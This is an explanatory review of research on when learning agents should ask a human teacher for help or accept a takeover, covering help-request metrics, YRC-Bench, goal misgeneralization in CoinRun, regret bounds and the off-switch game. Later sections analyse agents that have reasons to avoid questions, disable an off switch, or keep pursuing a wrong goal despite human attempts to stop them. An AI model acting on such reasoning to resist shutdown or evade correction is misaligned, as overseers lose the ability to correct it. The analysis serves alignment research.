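Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

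Arm A scores 0.57 and arm B scores 0.88. An arm that asked in every carry would also score 0.57, so the assessor should report that baseline too.

The same benchmark, which tests programming agents on tasks with missing or contradictory information, runs each task without the option to ask, with the option, and with all the missing information supplied at the start. One model solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information but only 39.3% when it had to ask for it, so most of its failures came from poor asking rather than a lack of skill. For the mug, the equivalent is a run in which the assessor decides when the teacher takes over.

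### Deciding which requests were needed

To judge whether a request was needed, the assessor has to know what would have happened without it. In a simulator, they can save the state at the moment of the request and let the learner continue alone from there, say 20 times. On a real robot, the assessor can cause a known fault, as the handoff test for AutoIntervene did by shifting a box.

Comparing carries that had a request with carries that didn't is misleading, because a learner tends to ask when the task is hard. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) found this pattern in agents that operate computers for simulated users. Of the 609 questions those agents asked, 24% concerned a requirement that the user had left out, 53% concerned one that the user had already stated, and 23% concerned no requirement at all. Some questions about stated requirements may still be worthwhile, since some users want to confirm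 an action first. The assessor has to decide beforehand whether to count such confirmations as needless.

A request is late if the teacher can no longer prevent the failure. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) offers the step that makes the goal unreachable as a reference point for software agents. If a robot arm keeps moving while it waits, the assessor also has to subtract the teacher's response time to find the latest time to ask. If a mug tips after six seconds and the teacher needs three to respond, a request after four seconds is late.

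If the agent gives up while the goal is still reachable, no such step exists, so the paper uses the point where the agent gave up. These reference points tend to fall near the end of a run, so a rule that guesses only from position in the run can score well. The assessor should include such a rule for comparison.

Human judgement is another possible reference, but it varies with experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices intervened significantly earlier than intermediate and experienced operators, who waited until closer to the failure. A request that seems early to an expert could therefore seem late to a novice.

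Counting premature handbacks requires a time window. For example, a handback could count as premature if the teacher takes over again or the learner fails within ten steps. A system that never returns control to the learner has no premature handbacks, so the count is of little use without the share of steps the teacher controlled.

### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for comparing methods of deciding when to ask, named after the problem of learning to yield and request control. A novice program and an expert program share one body, such as a game character or a robot arm. At each step, a coordination policy decides which of the two acts, so the benchmark tests takeovers and handbacks together. The policy can use the current situation and the novice's internal calculations, but not the expert's internal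 calculations.

The novice has mastered its training tasks and has never worked with the expert. The test tasks differ from the training tasks, for example by having a larger maze, a harder game level or blocks of a different colour. The designer must choose a coordination policy before testing, without access to the expert or the test tasks.

Each expert step has a price. The benchmark computes

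score = reward from the task − α × R̄ × number of expert steps,

where R̄ is the expert's average reward per step on the test tasks, and α is a price between 0 and 1. At α = 1, a novice that leaves everything to the expert scores about zero.

In an invented example, the expert earns 10 points in 100 steps, so R̄ is 0.1. The novice alone earns 7 points. The pair earns 9 points with a coordination policy that uses the expert for 30 steps.

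| Who acts | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 1 | Average over all prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert only | 10 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Coordinated pair | 9 | 7.5 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Novice only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Since help is a greater burden for some designers than for others, Danesh and colleagues measure the score at six values of α, the penalty for help, and report the area under the resulting curve, which corresponds to the last column. The coordinated pair scores best on average, but the expert alone is better when α is below 1/7, and the novice alone is better when it is above 2/3. An assessor who knows how heavily to weigh the teacher's time should therefore look at the score for that α.

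Unlike the burden formula for ThriftyDAgger, this formula has no term for switching, so 30 one-step takeovers count the same as one 30-step takeover.

### Rehearsing with a weakened novice

Most coordination policies have a setting to choose, such as the confidence below which the novice asks. The designer can't tune it on the test tasks, so Danesh and colleagues rehearse with substitutes:

| Role | In the real test | In the rehearsal |
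|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Unfamiliar tasks | Training tasks |
| Expert | The real expert | The fully trained novice |
| Novice | The fully trained novice | A weakened novice |

The fully trained novice can stand in for the expert because it is good at the training tasks. To make a weakened novice, the researchers halved the amount of training for games and mazes, and used 10 demonstrations instead of 100 for robot tasks. In the mug example, a designer could train one arm on 100 demonstrations and another on 10, let the first take over when the second asks for help, and pick the threshold for asking that gives the best score. The first arm would then use that threshold when it works with a human teacher.

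The rehearsal should be about as hard for the weakened novice as the real test is for the full one, so the designer needs an estimate of how well the full novice does on unfamiliar tasks. Even if the difficulty matches, a confidence threshold that suits the weakened novice may not suit the full one, because the two may struggle for different reasons. The weakened novice hasn't learned enough about familiar tasks, while the full novice faces tasks that have changed.

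Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they couldn't make a suitable weakened novice, and observed that the rehearsal worked poorly in many of them. Their results therefore come from cases that favour the method.

### What the benchmark found

The study evaluated more than 2,600 coordination policies from 23 methods in 19 environments: 3 grid mazes, 11 video games and 5 robot manipulation tasks. No method came first in more than three environments. Counting first places is a harsh measure, since there were more methods than environments and a method that always came second would score zero.

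More worryingly, a rule that called the expert at random, with a fixed probability at each step that was tuned in the rehearsal, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Among those methods, rules based on the novice's confidence in its action did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Deep SVDD learns a compact region around the training data and flags whatever falls outside it.

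To estimate the best possible score, the researchers trained coordination policies by reinforcement learning directly on the test tasks, with the real expert. The other methods often scored far lower, especially in the games and robot tasks. Part of that gap may be impossible to close, because no real designer can train a policy this way.

The researchers then tested which component limited performance. Choosing the settings using real test results instead of the rehearsal made little difference in most environments. Replacing the simple asking rules with policies trained on the test tasks brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. The rules were therefore the main limitation, and most of them compare a single number with a threshold.

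In 15 of the 19 environments, the policies trained on the test tasks also did better when they received the raw observations than when they received only the novice's internal signals. A novice that has learned to do a task alone may compute little that indicates when it needs help.

All the experts were programs, so the benchmark leaves out human delays and errors.

### Confident about the wrong goal

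A learner can be skilled and confident while pursuing something its teacher never wanted. In goal misgeneralization, an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its training rewarded (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent gets stuck or acts aimlessly.

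Their main example is CoinRun, a video game in which a character crosses gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so running to the right always led to the reward. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it and went to the end.

An arm that learns from demonstrations can make the same mistake. If the teacher always puts the mug on a coaster at the right-hand end of the table, the arm may learn to go to the right-hand end. Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to the ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning.

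### Asking for help in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an agent would ask for help in time. The agent had trained with the coin at the right-hand end of each level. Its mentor was another program that had trained with the coin in random places. Whenever the agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for one step. The tests covered 1,000 levels with the coin in random places.

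The agent asked when its confidence in its action fell below a threshold. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of confidence, and with each the agent got the coin more often than without help, even when it asked very rarely.

But the agent made most of its requests at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. It rarely asked when it met the coin in the middle of the level. When the threshold was set so that 20% of the training steps would have fallen below it, the agent made requests in about 20% of the test steps. Other percentages matched just as closely, so moving the coin had hardly changed how often the agent was unsure.

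Asking at random worked significantly better than all five confidence rules, and about as well as Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests bring in the mentor earlier, before the agent has gone wrong.

They also trained two coordination policies directly on the test levels to see how much better an agent could do. One received the game screen and asked for help in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features and asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it, mostly near ledges, where the coin often was.

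Both policies got the coin far more often than the other methods, and more often than the mentor did alone. The second policy did so without reacting to the coin at all. An assessor who looked only at success and the number of requests would have missed this.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal features don't represent the coin. The experiment doesn't quite prove this, since a policy can fail to use information that its features contain. If they are right, though, no threshold on those features could detect that the coin has moved.

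Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 follow-up by Czempin and colleagues in which the mentor, once called, keeps control for the rest of the level. Two simple rules worked best: calling the mentor when the agent's confidence in its most likely action was low, and calling with the same small probability at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble did no better than randomly deciding at the start of each level whether to call the mentor.

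Asking with a fixed probability works because it mostly catches agents that are taking too long. If, for illustration, an agent asks with 1% probability at each step, it has a 39% chance of asking if it finishes in 50 steps and a 95% chance if it wanders for 300. Plaut points out that this suffices only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun, and he suggests a harder version in which the character dies on reaching the wrong goal. The method would also be inadequate for an arm that pours the coffee, since it could pour into the wrong container before it had taken too long.

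### Why confidence can hide a wrong goal

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two goals produce the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere. Training can produce a policy that pursues either goal, and that policy need not represent the other goal as a possibility.

Like policy steering, the method in *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (2026) considers several interpretations of what a user wants. If the interpretations call for different actions, the goal is uncertain. Any doubt that remains within a single interpretation is about the action.

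Suppose a CoinRun agent can either stop for the coin or keep running. An agent whose goal is the wall keeps running with probability 0.97, and one whose goal is the coin does so with probability 0.03. If an agent considers both goals equally likely, its probability of running is 0.5, which is one bit of uncertainty. An agent that has learned only the wall goal has 0.19 bits of uncertainty. If agents ask for help when their uncertainty exceeds 0.5 bits, the agent considering both goals asks, and the one that has learned only the wall goal runs past the coin.

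An ensemble can fail in the same way, because all its networks may learn to run to the right if that is easier than recognising a coin. Calibrating a set of options doesn't help either if every option serves the wrong goal.

### Tests that pull the goals apart

The assessor therefore has to create situations in which the intended goal and a plausible substitute require different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call these "distinguishing levels". For the mug, the simplest test is to move the coaster to the middle of the table and record whether the arm stops there, asks before passing it, or asks only at the empty end.

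These trials need a separate success rate, because if they make up 5% of a test, an arm that fails all of them can still score 95%. They also need a base rate, because an agent can get a coin by accident on its way to the wall. Langosco and colleagues measured how often the agent would collect an invisible coin. The difference can be small. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%.

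A forced choice can show which feature the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) extended this test to all 276 pairs of 24 objects. An agent's choices on some pairs predicted which object it would favour in about 90% of the others. Goals learned early in training also persisted after the agent had learned a new one, so an assessor should repeat the old tests after a correction.

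Another test is to remove the obstacle where the agent normally stops. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable, and the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, because it had learned to move right rather than to reach the wall.

The agent's own estimate of future reward would have given a different answer. It was highest at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. A risk estimate like ThriftyDAgger's could be wrong in the same way and rate the empty end of the table as a success.

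All these tests require someone to guess what the agent might have learned instead. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automate part of this work. Their training program searches for levels with high regret, which is the gap between the best possible reward and what the agent earns, and trains the agent on them more often. An agent that heads for the corner of a maze regardless of where the cheese is has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere.

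With ordinary training, agents in two of the three environments pursued the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing ones. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The search for high regret usually worked with smaller shares, but in one environment it did worse than ordinary training when the program had to estimate the best possible reward from the agent's own attempts.

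An assessor could use the same kind of search to find test cases, given a reliable way to score them. But the search only covers what the simulator can vary. The program prevented the error when it could edit levels in ways that separated the two goals, even though the original training levels contained no such cases. If a table simulator never moves the coaster, the search can't reveal that the arm is ignoring it.

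## What can be proved about a learner that asks for help

A proof covers every situation that meets its assumptions, including those that no person or search program has created for a test. Its value depends on how realistic the assumptions are and how strong the conclusion is.

### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives 1 point per step, the other leads to a state that gives nothing, and neither state has an exit. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. The agent can only guess, and it can't learn from a wrong guess because there is no second try. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point with two environments that are identical except that the safe and disastrous actions are swapped,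 so every algorithm does badly in at least one.

Theorists measure this kind of failure by regret:

regret = teacher's expected total reward − learner's expected total reward,

where each acts for T steps from the same starting point. A teacher who knows the way to Heaven earns about T points. A learner that guesses earns about half as much on average, so its regret is about T/2 and doubles whenever T doubles. The usual aim is regret that grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero.

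Some theorists instead compare the learner's actions with the best ones available in the situations it reaches. By that measure, an agent in Hell incurs no further regret, since every action there is equally bad. Plaut and colleagues compare two separate runs, so the same agent has a regret of T − 1.

Most learning theory assumes that the agent can repair any mistake or start again. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped this assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They proved that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every computable environment will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to cause its own destruction. The proof assumes that no course of action earns near-perfect reward forever. Their own agent leaves exploration to a mentor.

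A teacher who knows the way can solve the Heaven or Hell problem with one answer. But a robot arm never meets exactly the same situation twice, so it will never stop asking unless it can reuse old answers in new situations.

### Reusing an answer in a similar situation

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a learner whose only aim is to avoid irreparable harm. At each step, it either acts or asks the teacher, who shows what they would do. The chance of getting through the whole run safely is the product of the chances at each step, so a learner that is 99.99% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of surviving 10,000 steps. The conformal guarantee limits how often a robot's list of options lacks the right one, but here the learner's total risk over the whole run has to approach the teacher's.

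The main assumption is called local generalization. If μ(s, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation s, then

|μ(s, teacher's action in s) − μ(s, teacher's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance between s and s′.

The constant L limits how much worse a teacher's earlier answer can become as the situation changes. Suppose only the mug's distance from the laptop varies, and L is 0.001 per centimetre. If the mug is 32 centimetres away and the arm copies what the teacher did at 30, its chance of avoiding a spill is at most 0.002 lower than with the teacher's own choice at 32. L has to be large enough to hold even where the chance of a spill changes fastest with distance.

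Plaut and colleagues proved that local generalization alone doesn't make it safe for a learner to ask rarely. If the teacher's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any learner whose questions become rare is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the teacher never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, and the learner can't infer the right action in one section from the others. A learner that asks rarely therefore has to guess in most sections. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but with so many of them, the chance of finishing the run without a catastrophe approaches zero.

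The positive result therefore also assumes that the teacher follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. An example is a teacher who passes the laptop on the left whenever the mug starts to the left of some fixed line, provided that the starting positions are reasonably spread out. The learner then works as follows:

1. It predicts the teacher's action from earlier answers.
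2. It looks for a nearby situation in which it had asked for help and the teacher chose that same action.
3. If it finds one within a distance ε, it carries out its prediction. Otherwise it asks and does what the teacher shows.
4. It also asks at random steps, whether or not they look unfamiliar, to improve its predictions.

As T grows, both the additional risk compared with the teacher and the share of steps with a question go to zero.

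### Three reductions

An arm can avoid spills by never moving, so the 2025 paper extends the result to a learner that has to earn reward. The proof consists of three reductions, each turning a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

The proof starts from a standard learner that finds out the right action after every step and makes few wrong predictions. In the first reduction, the learner finds out the right action only at k randomly chosen steps, which multiplies the limit on the number of wrong predictions by T/k. The second adds the familiarity check, so that a wrong prediction can lose at most L × ε. The third uses the fact that an irreparable mistake can lose at most the reward for the rest of the run, which is no more than T.

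The table shows the main term at each stage, without constants or logarithms, when a situation is described by n numbers and k and ε are set as in the paper.

| After reduction | Quantity limited | Main term | With n = 10 and T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong predictions | T^(1/(2n+2)) | 1.9 |
| 2 | Total additional risk | T^(−1/(2n+2)) | 0.53 |
| 3 | Regret | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) | about 530,000 |

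The number of questions has the same main term as the regret, and both grow more slowly than T. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces irreversible mistakes and infinitely many possible situations.

### How long the guarantee takes to matter

If its input consists of ten numbers and it runs for a million steps, the learner may ask for help in more than half of the steps and may lose more than half of the reward that the teacher would have earned. The next table shows how slowly this share falls. Kelly and colleagues' driving learner received seven numbers as input, and a camera image contains thousands.

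| Numbers describing a situation | Share after a million steps | Share after a billion steps | Steps until the share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.6% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 10⁶ |
| 7 | 42% | 27% | 10¹⁶ |
| 10 | 53% | 39% | 10²² |

At ten steps per second, 10²² steps would take about 30 trillion years. These figures also leave out the factors L and d log T in the regret bound, where d measures how complicated the class of policies is. Even if L, d and all the hidden constants equal 1, the logarithm multiplies the figures for a million steps by about 14. With two or more numbers, the bound then exceeds the total reward available, so it rules nothing out.

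These are worst-case limits, and a real learner might do much better. Plaut and colleagues attribute the exponent to the number of questions needed to cover an n-dimensional space, and to their learner starting with no data. They expect that an initial set of recordings could improve the bounds significantly. A robot that learns from demonstrations has such a set, but nobody has yet proved how much it improves the bounds. Caution is also needed with DAgger's bounds because, as Gao and colleagues point out, they don't guarantee performance with a finite amount of data.

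### When the learner misjudges similarity

The learner must correctly measure how far the present situation is from earlier ones, but it doesn't need to know L or the best way to describe situations. Plaut and colleagues compare this requirement to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which doesn't exist.

If the true distance between two situations is never more than three times the measured one, a wrong prediction does at most three times as much harm, and so does the whole run. The guarantee fails if two situations look almost identical but need different actions. An open mug and one with a transparent lid may differ by a few pixels, but an agent can safely tilt only the one with the lid. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a medical scan on which a 3-millimetre spot and a 3.1-millimetre spot carry very different risks. A suitable description would have to place the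 two far apart, which requires knowing that the difference matters.

The same could happen to the CoinRun agent, whose internal features may not represent the coin. If they don't, a level with a moved coin would look familiar under a distance computed from those features, and the learner would run past the coin without asking. Some assumption like local generalization is needed, though, because Plaut and colleagues proved that without it a learner can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even when the teacher's policy is simple.

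### Earlier guarantees

Two earlier results don't need a measure of distance. In both, the learner starts with a list of hypotheses and discards or downgrades those that fit the teacher's behaviour poorly.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), the learner starts with a list of possible teacher policies. After each answer, it updates the probability of every policy and keeps those that are still plausible. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these policies assigns to that action, and asks the teacher for help with the remaining probability.

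Suppose the learner has kept two policies. One passes the laptop on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and the other has probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The learner goes left with probability 0.4, goes right with probability 0.3, and asks with the remaining 0.3. As long as the teacher's policy is among those the learner keeps, the learner never chooses an action on its own with a higher probability than the teacher would.

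Cohen and colleagues proved that the learner's questions become rare and that events extremely unlikely under the teacher remain unlikely under the learner. In their simulation, a travel agent described suitable restaurants for three demanding clients, who left if the recommendations didn't match their tastes. The learner had about half a million possible policies to consider. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked an average of 487 questions, or about 4% of the times when a client needed a restaurant, and no client left.

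The theorem guarantees far less than this performance. It limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking. If all the policies start out equally likely, the limit for this simulation is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. Performance can therefore be good even when the theorem gives no useful limit, but the evidence for it then comes from the simulation.

Kosoy's learner has a list of N hypotheses about both the environment and the teacher, and there are finitely many situations and actions. It picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, it checks whether the teacher might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If not, the teacher acts instead.

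For a planning horizon of a million steps, the main term of the bound is about 32,000 for regret and about 32 for the number of steps the teacher takes. The omitted factors are again large. The regret bound includes N^(3/2), so it reaches a million with only ten hypotheses.

The three results require different things of the teacher:

| Result | Possible situations | Assumptions about the teacher | What the learner approaches |
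|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Any, including ones that depend on the whole past | Follows a policy on the learner's list, possibly with some randomness | The teacher's behaviour |
| Kosoy | A finite number | Never takes a ruinous action, and has some chance of taking the best one | The best possible reward |
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many, with a known distance between them | Follows a fixed policy from a learnable class, and similar situations call for similar actions | At least the teacher's reward |

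Kosoy's learner can surpass its teacher because it observes rewards and plans for itself. According to *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, an earlier version of that result required a better teacher, whose most likely action was always the best one.

### A wrong or absent teacher

The guarantees of Cohen and colleagues and of Plaut and colleagues are relative to the teacher. If the teacher spills coffee on the keyboard once in 100 carries, a learner that does the same has no regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell argue that anyone who uses such a system where the stakes are high should provide a teacher who is almost always safe, and perhaps abandon the application if none exists.

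A single mistake by the teacher can do more harm in Kosoy's system. The learner assumes that the teacher never takes a ruinous action, so if a distracted teacher takes one and avoids ruin by luck, the learner discards every hypothesis under which that action is ruinous, including the true one. The learner may later repeat the action without asking.

Even a careful teacher may not fit the assumptions. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that imitating the expert perfectly is often impossible in practice. One reason is that the teacher may see something the learner can't. If the teacher slows down because a child outside the robot's view is approaching the table, no policy based on the robot's cameras can reproduce that decision.

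Asking for help has one advantage over relying on the teacher to watch and step in. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, warn that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never accidentally take those actions. A teacher who answers a question only has to choose a safe action and doesn't need to spot the danger in the agent's plan.

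All three results also assume that the teacher is available whenever the learner asks. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) examines a learner with no teacher, which can either follow an existing policy or do nothing for a reward of zero. The learner experiments only near familiar situations, where mistakes are bad but not catastrophic, and does nothing elsewhere. It also stops experimenting wherever the evidence shows that acting does harm.

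If the situations keep coming from the same source, its regret also grows more slowly than time, with the main term proportional to time raised to the power (n+1)/(n+2). But Liaw and Plaut proved that no learner can achieve this if every situation is far from familiar, because the learner has no safe way to find out whether acting would help.

The method also needs a safe way to do nothing, which a car in fast traffic doesn't have. Doing nothing doesn't show what would have happened if the arm had acted, so without a teacher's answer the arm has no basis for behaving differently the next time it reaches the same place.

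## Whether a learner has reason to ask and to accept a takeover

In all the methods described so far, the learner asks because a designer gave it a rule for asking. If the learner also has an objective, such as delivering as many mugs as possible, the rule and the objective can conflict. A question takes time, and a takeover may end a delivery that the arm would have completed. An agent that plans well enough to notice this has a reason to avoid questions and takeovers. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the similar example of a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to avoid being switched off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

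A designer can try to remove the conflict by choosing an objective that asking and yielding also serve.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed what researchers now usually call an assistance game. A human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on the situation, both their actions and θ, a description of what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with probabilities for the possible values of θ and updates them as it watches the human.

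The robot's objective is always to get the human what they want, and only its estimate of θ changes. If it sees someone make coffee every morning, it should learn that this person wants coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the teacher does the task as if nobody were learning from it. In an assistance game, the teacher has a reason to teach. In one example from the paper, a human makes two office supplies, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 each of paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to the human and a staple 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, and a robot that expects this behaviour would then make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

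In the same way, a teacher who knows the arm is learning might carry the mug in a wider arc around the laptop than they otherwise would. The teacher's answers and takeovers are also evidence about θ. If the teacher grabs the joystick, the carry was probably going badly by the teacher's standards, which also determine the robot's reward.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a simpler model to analyse whether this gives a robot enough reason to yield. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know what it is worth to the human. It can bypass the human and act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off.

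Suppose a robot believes the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4 (invented numbers), and being off is worth 0. The table gives the average value of each choice for this robot and for one that is certain the action is worth +10.

| Robot's choice | Unsure | Certain of +10 |
|---|---|---|
| Act without asking | −2 | 10 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a perfect judge | 6 | 10 |
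| Defer to a judge who errs one time in five | 3.2 | 8 |
| Defer to a coin toss | −1 | 5 |

A perfect judge allows the action only when it is good, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The judge who errs one time in five allows a good action with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.2, so the expected value is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2. The coin toss is unrelated to the action's value, so deferring to it is worse than switching off. A robot that treats the off switch as a random event therefore has no reason to leave it working.

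Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the robot is certain of the action's value, deferring is optimal only if the human never errs. In the table, when the robot is certain, acting is worth 10 and deferring to the fallible judge is worth 8, so the robot no longer has a reason to defer.

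If p is the probability that the action is good, acting is worth 30p − 20 and deferring to the fallible judge is worth 12p − 4. The robot should switch off when p is below 1/3, defer when p is between 1/3 and 8/9, and act when p is above 8/9, so it can have reason to act without deferring even when it isn't completely certain.

A robot is sometimes right not to let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Making a robot as uncertain as possible to keep it obedient can make it less useful. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) extends the analysis to a robot that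 estimates the human's preferences with a machine-learning model. If the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch working only if the model retains some uncertainty.

### When the agent has learned enough

As an agent learns what people want, it becomes less uncertain and has less reason to defer. This objection is known as the problem of fully updated deference. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to the research agenda of CHAI, Russell's group at Berkeley.

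The agent might block the off switch even before its uncertainty shrinks. Suppose it could do so, watch the human until it knows whether the action is good, and only then decide. If it always reaches the right conclusion, this plan is worth 6, compared with 3.2 for deferring to the fallible judge. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the objective. They warn that other sources could give the robot a reason to disable its switch and learn from those sources first.

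One reply is that an agent that has correctly learned what people want does no harm by ceasing to defer. It would also still have a reason to listen when people know something about the world that it doesn't, such as that someone is about to move the laptop. But this assumes the learning went well, and people want an off switch mainly in case it didn't. The agent's uncertainty about the goal can't protect them if the procedure for resolving it is flawed.

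### When the agent starts from the wrong beliefs

Suppose the action is good with probability 0.6, but the agent estimates 0.95. It then calculates that acting is worth 8.5 and deferring to the fallible judge is worth 7.4, so it acts. People get −2 on average, instead of the 3.2 they would get if it deferred. An agent with a misgeneralized goal, such as one that confidently runs past the coin, could make the same mistake.

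An agent can also lack a reason to accept a takeover because it is uncertain about the wrong thing. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* illustrates the dispute with an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour and is unsure only about the colour. This AI has a reason to ask which colour people prefer, but not to let anyone stop it from making paperclips.

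*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows that wrong beliefs can prevent correction even in a tiny assistance game. A human and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The human places the third block, and the robot places the fourth.

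A standard robot assumes that the human chooses as if working alone. Someone who wants the wide shape has to place the block at the side, while someone who wants the tall shape might equally well start with either position. Suppose the human wants the wide shape, but the robot initially gives it a probability of only 25%. If the human places the block at the side, the probability rises to

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 40%.

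The robot still considers the tall shape more likely, so it puts its block on top and completes that shape. If the human places the block on top instead, the robot adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever the robot's initial belief in the tall shape is above two thirds, the human cannot prevent the robot from completing it.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human chooses a move with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wants the tall shape would place the block on top, because that move makes the goal clear. If the human places the block at the side, the robot therefore concludes that the goal is the wide shape, however unlikely it had thought that was. The researchers proved that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal solution if every possible goal has its own move and signaling the goal with that move leaves the human no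 worse off. The office-supply game fails this condition, since the more informative choice left the human 0.02 worse off.

The remedy corrects wrong probabilities but can't add a goal missing from the robot's list. It also depends on the human taking care to signal the right goal. Someone who wants the tall shape but absent-mindedly starts at the side would now get the wide one, even if the standard robot would have guessed correctly. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that the robot's responsiveness is an advantage even when its model of the human is inaccurate, because it gives people more control over the outcome. They checked the method only with calculations for this block example, so it is unclear how often real people would send the wrong signal.

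### When the agent knows something the human doesn't

An agent with the right goal and accurate beliefs can still have a reason to act without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI assistant that helps someone delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the human knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations of operating system and code are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

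| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the human has to decide without knowing which code it is. The human's best policy is then to allow it on version 2.0 and refuse it on 1.0, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0, because the human can then infer from a request which code the assistant has. The best assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational and both want the same thing.

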